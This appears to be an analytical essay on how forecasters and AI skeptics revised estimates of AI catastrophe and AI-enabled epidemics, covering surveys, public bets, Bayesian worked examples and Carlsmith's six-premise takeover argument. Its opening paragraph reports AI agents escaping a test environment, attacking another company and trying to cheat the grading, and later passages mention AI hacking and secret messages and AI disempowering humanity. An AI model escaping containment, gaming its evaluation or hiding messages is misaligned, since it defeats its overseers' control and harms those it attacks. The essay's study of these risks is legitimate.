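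In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, says that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test graded them and how to cheat on it. Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. In September, a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development the same month.

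The break-ins come close to what the 2023 skeptics said would worry them, but LEAP's ninth survey came too early to show how forecasters reacted. No published measurement shows whether superforecasters' estimates have risen since June.

Some researchers say they have become more worried. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had already warned about AI for years, so his increased worry doesn't show that skeptics changed their minds.

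Two sets of estimates come from after the summer. On September 10, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from four leading AI models. Their median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two are more than twice the LEAP experts' estimates. The institute has not published forecasts that the same models made before the summer's events, so it is unclear whether those events raised the estimates. The models' estimates for 2050 also ranged widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%, and nobody knows whether AI systems that forecast ordinary events well can also forecast catastrophes well.

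The other set comes from a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in early October. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, just over four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. In December 2024, about half of AI Impacts' respondents had put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. The new poll shows no sign of a sudden jump in concern, but it had a small sample, asked a different question, and did not repeat an earlier survey.

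## What happened when a forecast about AI and biology was overtaken?

XPT participants forecast both AI progress and AI risk, but few said how much AI progress should change their risk estimates. In the winter of 2024–25, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a smaller danger, a large human-caused epidemic. They estimated how likely it was, and how likely it would be if AI matched leading virologists on a difficult test. AI reached that level within months, years before most of them expected. Their own answers implied that their risk estimates should then rise about fivefold.

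### What the experts said in advance

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what large language models could do.

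One of these assumptions involved the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can work out why a virology experiment went wrong. Participants had to imagine that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on it in the first quarter of 2026. Seth Donoughe, a co-author who works at the pandemic prevention nonprofit SecureBio, told TIME that safety experts had long seen troubleshooting as a major obstacle for terrorist groups seeking a biological weapon.

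The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians and says the superforecasters' answers were similar.

| Assumption | Chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
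| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and keep the leading models' weights private. Governments would require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They gave that answer for the influenza scenario, but the virology test raised their estimates by a similar amount, so they would probably have expected safeguards to help there too.

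*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on a discussion forum, points out that only 3% of the roughly 1,500 experts the institute invited completed the survey. The institute had told them it would take 5 to 15 hours. People willing to spend that long on the subject may worry about it more than their colleagues do. That is a good reason to doubt the 0.3%, but a weaker reason to doubt the fivefold increase, because the same people gave both of the estimates being compared.

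### The result arrived early

Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched it. The institute thinks AI had probably met another of the thirteen assumptions by doing well on long written questions about biological threats.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the month the survey opened. Many participants were therefore predicting for the 2030s something that an existing model could probably already do, or nearly do. The XPT's forecasters made a similar mistake when they overlooked Minerva's score on MATH.

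The experts' low starting estimate makes sense if they thought an early result was unlikely. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists by early 2026. Let *p* be the chance of that result and *r* the risk without it. Then

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

Since *r* can't be negative, *p* can't be more than 20%. If the expert thought the result was 5% likely, *r* would be about 0.24%. The 0.3% was therefore mostly an estimate for a world where AI had not yet matched the virologists. An expert who learned that it had would need a new reason to keep that estimate.

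TIME reported the findings in July 2025 under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline's claim follows from the experts' answers, but nobody had gone back to ask whether they now believed it. The institute told TIME it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they said they would, but it does not appear to have published such a survey.

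### A different group gave the old answer

The closest substitute is a later survey, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. In August 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site told the institute about an experiment it was running to test whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The institute then surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. It does not say whether any of them had taken part in the earlier study.

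Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' starting estimate. Those experts had said their estimate would be five times as high once AI matched the virologists, and AI had done so at least four months before the new estimate. The new question also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion in damage, whatever the death toll, so the new estimate should, if anything, have been slightly higher.

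A quarter of the group estimated 0.005% or less, and another quarter estimated 1% or more. With such a wide spread, the median of 77 people's answers is imprecise. But at least three-quarters of them gave 1% or less, well short of 1.5%, so chance in the sample is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Differences between the two groups of experts could still explain this. Perhaps the earlier experts did raise their estimates, and the newcomers would have given a much lower figure if AI had made no progress. Some of the newcomers also may not have heard about o3's result.

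Others may have thought safeguards had already reduced the danger. AI companies had begun adding protections, and Anthropic had activated extra ones for a new Claude model in spring 2025. But TIME noted in July that American law still did not require DNA companies to check what their customers ordered, so an important part of the safeguards that had reassured the earlier experts was missing.

A less flattering possibility is that the 1.5% was never a good guide to what the experts would come to believe. Several of the thirteen assumptions described quite different abilities but raised the experts' estimates by about the same amount. Some experts may have felt that any alarming development they were asked to imagine should make a difference, and so given a higher number each time. They see a real test result alongside a lot of other news and can dismiss it much more easily.

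### A trial that lowered the estimates

Active Site's experiment gave forecasters a better reason to discount the virology test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting a set of tasks without human guidance. Active Site randomly assigned about half of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

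The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The institute asked its forecasters to predict this share before the results came out.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, but this was only one experiment and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Still, the superforecasters' caution, which had hurt their benchmark forecasts, worked better for predicting what people could do with the technology.

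The trial does not rule out a benefit from AI. Only nine people finished all three tasks, four with AI and five without, which is far too few to detect a moderate benefit. Participants with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated benefit is much smaller than the virology test seemed to suggest.

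Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and estimated the risk again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. These are the only published figures in this case that follow the same people before and after new evidence. They show that some forecasters will lower their risk estimates when AI turns out to be less useful than they expected, but not whether forecasters raise them as readily when AI turns out to be more useful.

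### Did they follow their own conditional estimates?

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the risk would depend on the results of such a trial. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of an outbreak if 5% of beginners succeeded at the core tasks, and 1.3% if half of them did. About 5% succeeded with AI, and the forecasters ended up at 0.2%, close to the 0.3% given for that result. It isn't clear whether those conditional estimates were made before or after the results. Either way, the match shows little, because the forecasters had started at 0.3% and would have matched the estimate even if they had ignored the trial.

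Two other answers are harder to reconcile, because the forecasters seem to have been less worried by a high success rate when they expected one than when they were only imagining one. When the institute asked them to imagine that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it, their median risk estimate was 0.7%. Yet before they saw the real results, the median forecaster had expected 27% of beginners to succeed with AI in 2025, and the median risk estimate was only 0.3%.

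A forecaster could defend both answers. The group had also expected 12% of beginners to succeed with the internet alone. If that many could already do the work without AI, and no such epidemic had followed, then something other than laboratory skill must be holding attackers back. A jump from 5% to 25%, by contrast, would mean that AI had removed an obstacle that was keeping people out. Probably few participants reasoned this way, but the defense is sound enough that the two medians don't prove a contradiction.

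The evidence is thin, but on balance it suggests that people update their forecasts less than their conditional estimates imply. If that is true of AI risk in general, LEAP's experts might not raise their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 to 10%, even if the rapid progress they were asked to assume happens.

A repeat of the trial could provide a much better test. After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if Active Site ran the trial again in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These modest increases could prove too low, as most of the benchmark forecasts did. If a new trial found that 25% succeeded, the institute could ask the same forecasters again and see whether they moved to 0.7%. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models yet.

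### How far the comparison with extinction goes

In the biology study, the danger comes from people using AI, whatever the AI's own goals. A superforecaster who doubts that AI would turn on humanity can still think it might help a terrorist or make a laboratory accident more likely. This may be why superforecasters and experts gave similar answers about epidemics after differing eightfold on extinction in the XPT. It may also explain why they said a test result would raise their estimates fivefold, while the 2023 skeptics said that excellent AI programming would leave theirs unchanged.

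The epidemic is also far less harmful than an AI catastrophe, which would kill more than 800 million people, about eight thousand times the death threshold for the epidemic. A skeptic who expects society to contain AI disasters long before they reach that size could accept every number in the biology study and still think extinction very unlikely.

Researchers can also test some of the steps between an AI model's abilities and an epidemic. Active Site put beginners in a laboratory and counted how many succeeded, and the result gave forecasters a reason to trust the benchmark less. No comparable experiment could show whether a highly capable AI would take control from humans, so a skeptic who dismisses benchmarks as a guide to extinction is much less likely to be proved right or wrong.

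The epidemic question does have a near deadline, but the outcome will probably provide little evidence about which estimate is right. The chance of no epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so a year without one would barely favor the lower figure. An epidemic would be five times as likely under the higher figure, but it would count as evidence only if investigators could agree that people had caused it, and they have argued for years about where Covid-19 came from.

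## How did individual skeptics respond?

Surveys show how a group's median moved, but rarely why any one person changed their mind. A few skeptics have explained themselves in blog posts and public bets. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a common pattern in which a company releases a model like GPT-4, people try it, and many who hadn't worried about AI destroying humanity become much more worried. He thinks this can make sense for people who didn't expect AI to improve so much so soon.

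People whose forecasts of progress were too low can respond in other ways. They can expect faster progress but keep the same risk estimate, change neither their forecast nor their risk estimate, or base their risk estimate on a different premise, such as who controls AI. There are examples of all four responses, but they can't be used to estimate how common each one is, because public figures are not a representative sample. They chose to publish their views, several of them enjoy betting, and people who quietly changed their minds left no record.

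### Expecting faster progress but no more danger

In 2022, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu read a post that gave a better than 30% chance of AI reaching "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. They thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet against it in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They would win if at most one of several milestones occurred by January 1, 2026. According to a prediction market on the bet, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the milestones included scores above 80% on every MMLU subject and above 90% on MATH.

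On November 4, 2022, Barnett announced that he would probably lose the bet, four days after the XPT's superforecasters made their last updates and almost four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu did so that December, two years before the deadline. In a comment on the market's page, one of them wrote that "my AI timelines were simply too long". He added that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and that past trends already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot. The bet was about milestones, so losing it didn't commit either of them to a view about risk.

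By then Barnett had also bet on fast progress, against Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row, as Barnett notes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. In January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT earned a D on Caplan's labor economics midterm, Barnett bet $500 that an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. A reader objected that anyone who relies on such a base rate will be right 95% of the time but will miss every transformative technology until it is obvious.

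Three months later, another reader ran the same exam on GPT-4. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, an A and what would have been the fourth-highest score in the class, even though it had failed to apply basic supply and demand to a question about mechanics' wages. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams independently has an even chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is 7 in 64, so Caplan's original forecast gave him roughly an 89% chance of winning the bet. He now put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%.

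He did not concede, partly because inflation was eroding what he would have to repay. He also wondered whether GPT-4 had been lucky or had seen his published answers, so he gave it his latest exam. It got another A, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* on April 3, 2023.

Caplan changed his mind quickly about what AI can do, but he still expects it to change the economy slowly. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he bets Barnett that world output won't exceed its previous peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a similar wager with a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling would take growth of about 7% a year. Those stakes make sense for Caplan only if he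 thinks the combined chance of the two extremes is below one in six. He expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

Caplan's view of extinction doesn't seem to have changed. Caplan (2017) called Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear of AI "fanciful" and paid him $100. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky, despite his fear of AI, had also underestimated its progress, having recently lost a bet that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, would not beat the champion Lee Sedol.

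In 2026, Caplan made the same kind of bet with Greg Colburn, paying $250 for a promise of $500. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he acknowledges that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the idea that it will cause human extinction. He says people who fear AI should consider his defeat even more foreseeable now than in 2017, but he apparently does not think fast progress gives anyone else a reason to start worrying.

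The bets are weak evidence of how low Caplan's estimate of the risk is. If he could safely earn 1% a year after inflation, $100 would grow to about $114 over 13 years, so Yudkowsky's promise of $200 is the better deal unless the chance of the world ending is above roughly 43%. For the Colburn bet, the threshold is close to 50%. Someone who gave AI extinction by 2030 a 20% chance, far more than any group median in the XPT, should have accepted both. Caplan's written statements are better evidence, but neither post explains why he thinks extinction is so unlikely, and slow progress may never have been part of the reason.

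### Changing neither view

Caplan's comparison with electricity resembles the position of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. They argue that what AI can do and how much it changes society are separate questions. Before a new capability has much effect, companies have to turn it into a reliable product, and people and institutions have to change how they work. That can take decades, even if benchmark scores rise quickly.

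The benchmark results of 2025 therefore do little to challenge their view, which has always assumed slow adoption of AI rather than slow improvement in the models. Evidence against it would have to show that people were adopting AI quickly, or that AI was doing great harm without being widely adopted.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote the 2024 essay against basing policy on extinction estimates. They republished it in October 2026, so two more years of rapid progress evidently hadn't changed their minds about that. They may have become somewhat more or less worried, but we can't tell without an estimate from them in either year.

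### Worrying for a different reason

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is one of the best-known critics of the idea that language models will lead to AGI. In mid-2023 he wrote *p(doom)*, whose title is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. He gave no figure, but said he couldn't construct a realistic scenario in which everyone dies. Like many XPT forecasters, he thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, since Covid killed only about one in a thousand people and even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. He also thought that super-smart machines were not close, and that GPT-4 had not raised the odds of doom.

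Marcus did not dismiss AI risk, though. He warned that failing to imagine a disaster is weak evidence that it won't happen. He criticized Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for assuming that people will always set AI's agenda. He also thought that an event killing at least 1% of the population, a lower threshold than the XPT's 10%, was much more likely than extinction.

Two years later, Marcus put the chance of extinction at "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. In a debate that May, he had still considered it vanishingly unlikely. The 3% figure is above the 1% threshold for an AI risk skeptic, but he gave no earlier number, so the size of the increase is unknown.

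The launch of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed Marcus's mind in July 2025. For days, Grok produced antisemitic and violent text, and xAI seemed to be correcting it by trial and error. Musk said at the launch that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Marcus had previously thought AI was unlikely to turn malicious any time soon, and that people who misused it could be stopped before they killed everyone. He now worried that one reckless and very powerful person could put a badly controlled AI in charge of a worldwide fleet of robots.

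Faster progress played no part in this. Marcus wrote in the same essay that Grok was a long way from AGI. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and wrote that many people would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns. AI has kept improving quickly on many tests since then, but that alone doesn't prove his AGI prediction wrong.

Marcus's estimate remains low partly because he sees AI progress as slow. His stated reasons for not going above 3% included that Grok was hardly smart enough to plan a world takeover and that Musk had almost no chance of building a billion robots this decade. His estimate could rise much further if he came to expect far more capable AI soon.

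He also thinks exaggerating AI's progress is dangerous in itself. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that the loudest doomers oversold generative AI and so made the companies building it far more powerful than they deserve to be. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety but doesn't call himself a doomer.

### Revising both

Liam Robins, a newsletter writer, published an itemized estimate of the risk in mid-2025 and revised it in August 2026. His first estimate, 3.38%, was already above 1%, and he made it long after the XPT, so he is not one of the skeptics whose 2022 forecasts failed. His case is useful because he shows how each part of the estimate changed.

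Robins starts from a list of claims, collected by the podcast host Liron Shapira, that are each a possible reason not to expect doom. He estimates how likely each claim is to be true and combines the estimates into what he calls his inside view. He then adjusts the result for other considerations, including what superforecasters think. The table shows the claims he changed, as reported in Robins (2026), *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*.

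| Part of the estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| Greater intelligence makes AI morally good | 30% | 15% |
| People will identify and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% |
| Inside view | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Weight on superforecasters' estimates | 80% | 60% |
| Final estimate | 3.38% | 17.42% |

For 2026, his figures imply the following chance that a misaligned AI takes over and doesn't spare humanity:

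0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.99 ≈ 33%.

The first number is the chance that AGI arrives by 2040. The next two are the chances that AI can far surpass human intelligence and that it can be a physical threat. The rest are the chances that greater intelligence doesn't make AI good, that it tries to conquer the universe, that researchers fail to align it with human wishes, that nobody stops it, and that it doesn't spare us. The other nine percentage points of his inside view seem to come mainly from futures in which things go badly even though AI doesn't turn on humanity.

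Almost none of this can happen unless AGI arrives, so raising the chance of AGI from 85% to 95% multiplies his whole inside view by about 1.12, taking it from 37.5% to 42%. His other two changes almost cancel out, so faster progress accounts for nearly all of the net change in his inside view. The change was small because he already expected AGI fairly soon.

Robins's final estimate rose mostly because he cut his inside view by less than he had in 2025. That year, he cut it by more than a factor of ten because humanity had survived every earlier prediction of doom, superforecasters weren't very worried, and AI developers and government officials seemed to think things would be fine. If he had made the same cuts in 2026, his final estimate would have been only about 4%.

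He now thinks two of the reasons were mistakes. He argues that most earlier prophets of doom knew little about the science they were warning about, while today's warnings come partly from leading AI researchers. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to observe an extinction. He thinks some developers see the danger but keep building. Developers have also become less reassuring. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help slow the pace of development.

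He still defers to superforecasters, but less than before. His final estimate gives 60% of the weight to their median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 40% to his inside view:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%.

If he had kept last year's weight of 80%, his estimate would have been about 9%, so trusting the superforecasters less nearly doubled it. He trusted them less partly because they had badly missed the Olympiad result, and he reasoned that if they could be that wrong about capabilities, they might be equally wrong about risk. He had expected rapid progress all along, so the failed forecasts raised his estimate mostly by reducing his trust in the forecasters.

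Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. He also averages two numbers that measure different things, the superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe and his own inside-view figure for a looser idea of doom. His change of mind is better evidence of how much a final estimate can depend on whom a person trusts than of how dangerous AI is.

He took AI systems' hacking and secret messages in 2026 as weak evidence that greater intelligence doesn't make AI good. But these incidents also drew attention from companies and governments before anything catastrophic had happened, which made him more hopeful that people would stop a dangerous AI in time. That added hope alone would have lowered his inside-view estimate from 37.5% to about 34%.

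## How much of a low risk estimate depends on slow progress?

Robins's inside view barely changed when he became more confident that AGI was coming, because he already thought it likely. The XPT's superforecasters also thought in 2022 that AGI would probably arrive this century, so doubt about its arrival can only partly explain why they put the risk of extinction from AI as low as 0.38%.

### What the 2022 estimates allow

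An estimate of AI extinction by 2100 has two parts. One comes from futures in which AGI arrives by some year *t*, and the other from futures in which it doesn't. The part from AGI futures equals the chance that AGI arrives by *t*, multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does. The other part can't be negative, so, writing P for probability,

P(extinction) ≥ P(extinction if AGI by *t*) × P(AGI by *t*).

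Dividing both sides by the chance of AGI gives a ceiling on the conditional estimate:

P(extinction if AGI by *t*) ≤ P(extinction) ÷ P(AGI by *t*).

The superforecasters' medians, as Hadshar reports them, produce these ceilings.

| AGI arrives by | Chance of that | Highest possible extinction risk by 2100 if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 74.8% | 0.38 ÷ 0.748 = 0.51% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 0.38 ÷ 0.205 = 1.85% |
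| 2030 | 1% | 0.38 ÷ 0.01 = 38% |

If someone with these estimates became certain that AGI would arrive by 2100, without changing their mind about how dangerous it would be, their extinction estimate could rise from 0.38% to at most 0.51%. Doubt that AGI will arrive this century therefore can't explain why the estimate was so low. Doubt that it will arrive early might explain it, since the estimate could rise to 1.85% if they were certain of AGI by 2050, and to 38% if they were certain of it by 2030.

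The conditional estimate reaches its ceiling only if all the risk comes from AGI that arrives by the given date. That is probably close to true for 2100, because an AI less capable than people would struggle to kill everyone. But it is absurd for 2030, because it would mean that AGI arriving in January 2031 posed no danger. The 38% shows only that a high figure is arithmetically possible.

The superforecasters' estimates for earlier dates are better evidence of what they expected from early AGI. They gave extinction by 2030 a 0.0001% chance, which implies at most a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2030 if AGI arrives by then. The same calculation for 2050 gives at most 0.15%. They apparently didn't expect AGI to kill everyone soon after it arrived, although AGI that arrived in 2049 would have little time to do so by 2050.

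The ceiling on extinction risk given AGI by 2100 is 3.4% for AI experts, nearly seven times the superforecasters' 0.51%. The two groups' extinction estimates differed by a factor of eight, so disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century could account for very little of the gap. Only five AI experts answered the AGI question, but any answer between 75% and 100% would give a ceiling of 3% to 4%.

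### Medians don't have to follow the rule

The inequality holds for each person whose estimates are consistent, but it can fail for group medians. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 20%, 75% and 90%, and the chance of extinction at 0.38%, 3% and 0.1%. Dividing the median chance of extinction, 0.38%, by the median chance of AGI, 75%, gives a ceiling of about 0.5%. Doing the same division for each person gives ceilings of 1.9%, 4% and 0.1%, with a median of 1.9%. Another problem with the XPT medians is that 88 superforecasters answered the extinction question but only 27 to 32 answered the one about AGI.

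The XPT's organizers checked this more directly by asking for conditional estimates in a survey after the tournament. Hadshar compares the answers with the same 78 superforecasters' earlier estimates. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and also to 1% when they assumed instead that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The AI experts who answered went from 2% to 6% under the AGI assumption and to 3% under the growth assumption.

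The superforecasters' 1% fits the rule, because in the same survey they gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, which puts the ceiling at 0.225% ÷ 0.13, or 1.7%. AGI by 2070 would then contribute 13% × 1% = 0.13 percentage points of risk. The other 0.095 points would come from futures without it, where the risk would be 0.095% ÷ 0.87, or about 0.11%. On these numbers, extinction is about nine times as likely with AGI by 2070 as without it.

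That looks like good evidence that timing mattered to them, but the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "the probability of human extinction", not specifically extinction caused by AI. The median superforecaster in the tournament had put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, so someone who read the question literally could have answered 1% without thinking that AGI added any risk. Most respondents probably understood that the question was about AI, but the increase could be smaller than it appears.

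### Revising 0.38% after the benchmark results

The benchmark results didn't prove that AGI would come early. They made fast progress more likely, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how far that should move a risk estimate. The example below has only two possible worlds, one with fast progress and one with slow progress. Its inputs are:

- a 10% chance of fast progress before the results came in;
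- a 50% chance of results like these if progress is fast;
- a 9.7% chance of such results overall, which is the average probability that superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes;
- five times as much risk if progress is fast, which is the ratio in the 2026 expert medians.

The revised chance of fast progress is

0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.097 ≈ 51.5%.

The next step is to find the risk in each world. If the risk with slow progress is *s*, the risk with fast progress is 5*s*, and the original estimate is their weighted average:

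0.9 × *s* + 0.1 × 5*s* = 1.4*s* = 0.38%.

So *s* is about 0.271%, and the risk with fast progress is about 1.357%. Using the revised chances as weights gives

0.485 × 0.271% + 0.515 × 1.357% ≈ 0.83%.

The estimate more than doubles but stays below 1%. Even a forecaster who became certain of fast progress would reach about 1.4%, less than half of the AI experts' 3%.

Anyone can dispute the inputs. The next table changes them one at a time.

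| Change to the example | Revised chance of fast progress | Revised risk | Risk if fast progress is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.83% | 1.36% |
| 5% chance of fast progress beforehand | 26% | 0.64% | 1.58% |
| 15% chance of fast progress beforehand | 77% | 0.97% | 1.19% |
| Results 30% likely if progress is fast | 31% | 0.61% | 1.36% |
| Results 80% likely if progress is fast | 82% | 1.17% | 1.36% |
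| Fast progress doubles the risk | 52% | 0.52% | 0.69% |
| Fast progress makes the risk 10 times as high | 52% | 1.13% | 2.00% |
| Fast progress makes the risk 20 times as high | 52% | 1.41% | 2.62% |

The original estimate matters most, because the updated estimate is proportional to it. A person who started at 3.8% would end at 8.3% with the same reasoning. The next most important input is how much more dangerous fast progress is than slow progress. If it is no more dangerous, the estimate stays at 0.38%, and if all the risk comes from fast progress, it rises to 1.96%. The strength of the evidence and the initial chance of fast progress have less effect. Raising the chance of seeing the results under fast progress to 97%, the most the other inputs allow, gives 1.36%. Raising the initial chance of fast progress to its maximum of 19.4% gives 1.07%.

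The chance of all four outcomes together was at most 2.3%, and using that figure instead of 9.7% would make the evidence much stronger. With a 10% initial chance of fast progress, the four results could be at most 23% likely under fast progress. At 23%, the forecaster would become certain that progress was fast, but the risk estimate would still be only 1.4%. For the estimate to reach the AI experts' 3% even with that certainty, fast progress would have to be about 34 times as dangerous as slow progress.

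The fivefold ratio is the weakest input because it comes from experts and concerns AI catastrophe, while the 0.38% figure comes from superforecasters and concerns extinction. The survey after the XPT implies a ninefold increase. Its wording is unclear, but its subject is closer to that of the 0.38% figure, and using its ratio would bring the revised estimate to about 1.1%.

It is also somewhat misleading to call both the results and the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario "fast progress". The fivefold ratio is based on that scenario, which requires far more of AI than high scores on three benchmarks and a set of Olympiad problems. A forecaster could accept that AI is improving quickly at mathematics and still give the scenario a low probability. For that forecaster, the results are weaker evidence than the example assumes, and 0.83% is too high.

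### Six steps to catastrophe

The example uses a single number for the danger of fast progress. Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI might seize power breaks that danger into steps, so we can see where superforecasters disagree with someone more worried. Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the argument, with funding from Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results.

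The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, can make and carry out plans, and understands what gaining power would involve. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, and every premise has a deadline of 2070. Twenty-one superforecasters gave separate estimates in September 2022. They later discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and the group made its last forecasts in May 2023.

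| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
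| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In 2023 the superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Multiplying those three gives the chance that by 2070 developers can build powerful AI, have strong incentives to do so, and find it hard to make that AI safe. That chance is 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. The last three premises multiply to 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith, which is about fifty times as high.

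Their doubts about timing therefore barely lowered the estimate. If they had been certain that developers could build such AI by 2070, the product of all six medians would have risen from 0.21% to 0.26%. If they had kept their own view of timing but used Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, the product would have risen to 1.7%. With their first three numbers and his last three, it would have been about 10%, twice his own estimate.

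Part of the difference is philosophical. Carlsmith notes that whether permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe depends largely on values, since humanity might live comfortably under AI rule. But the estimates still differ without this last premise, as the product of the first five is 0.5% for the superforecasters and 5.4% for Carlsmith.

Multiplying medians also gives a lower figure than the superforecasters' stated overall estimate of 1% in 2023. People who judge a long chain of steps may forget to assume that the earlier ones are true, which makes the later probabilities too low. Good Judgment asked the reviewers whether this had affected their answers. If the stated 1% is the better guide and the first three premises multiply to 42%, the last three must multiply to about 2.4%, which is still only a tenth of Carlsmith's figure for them.

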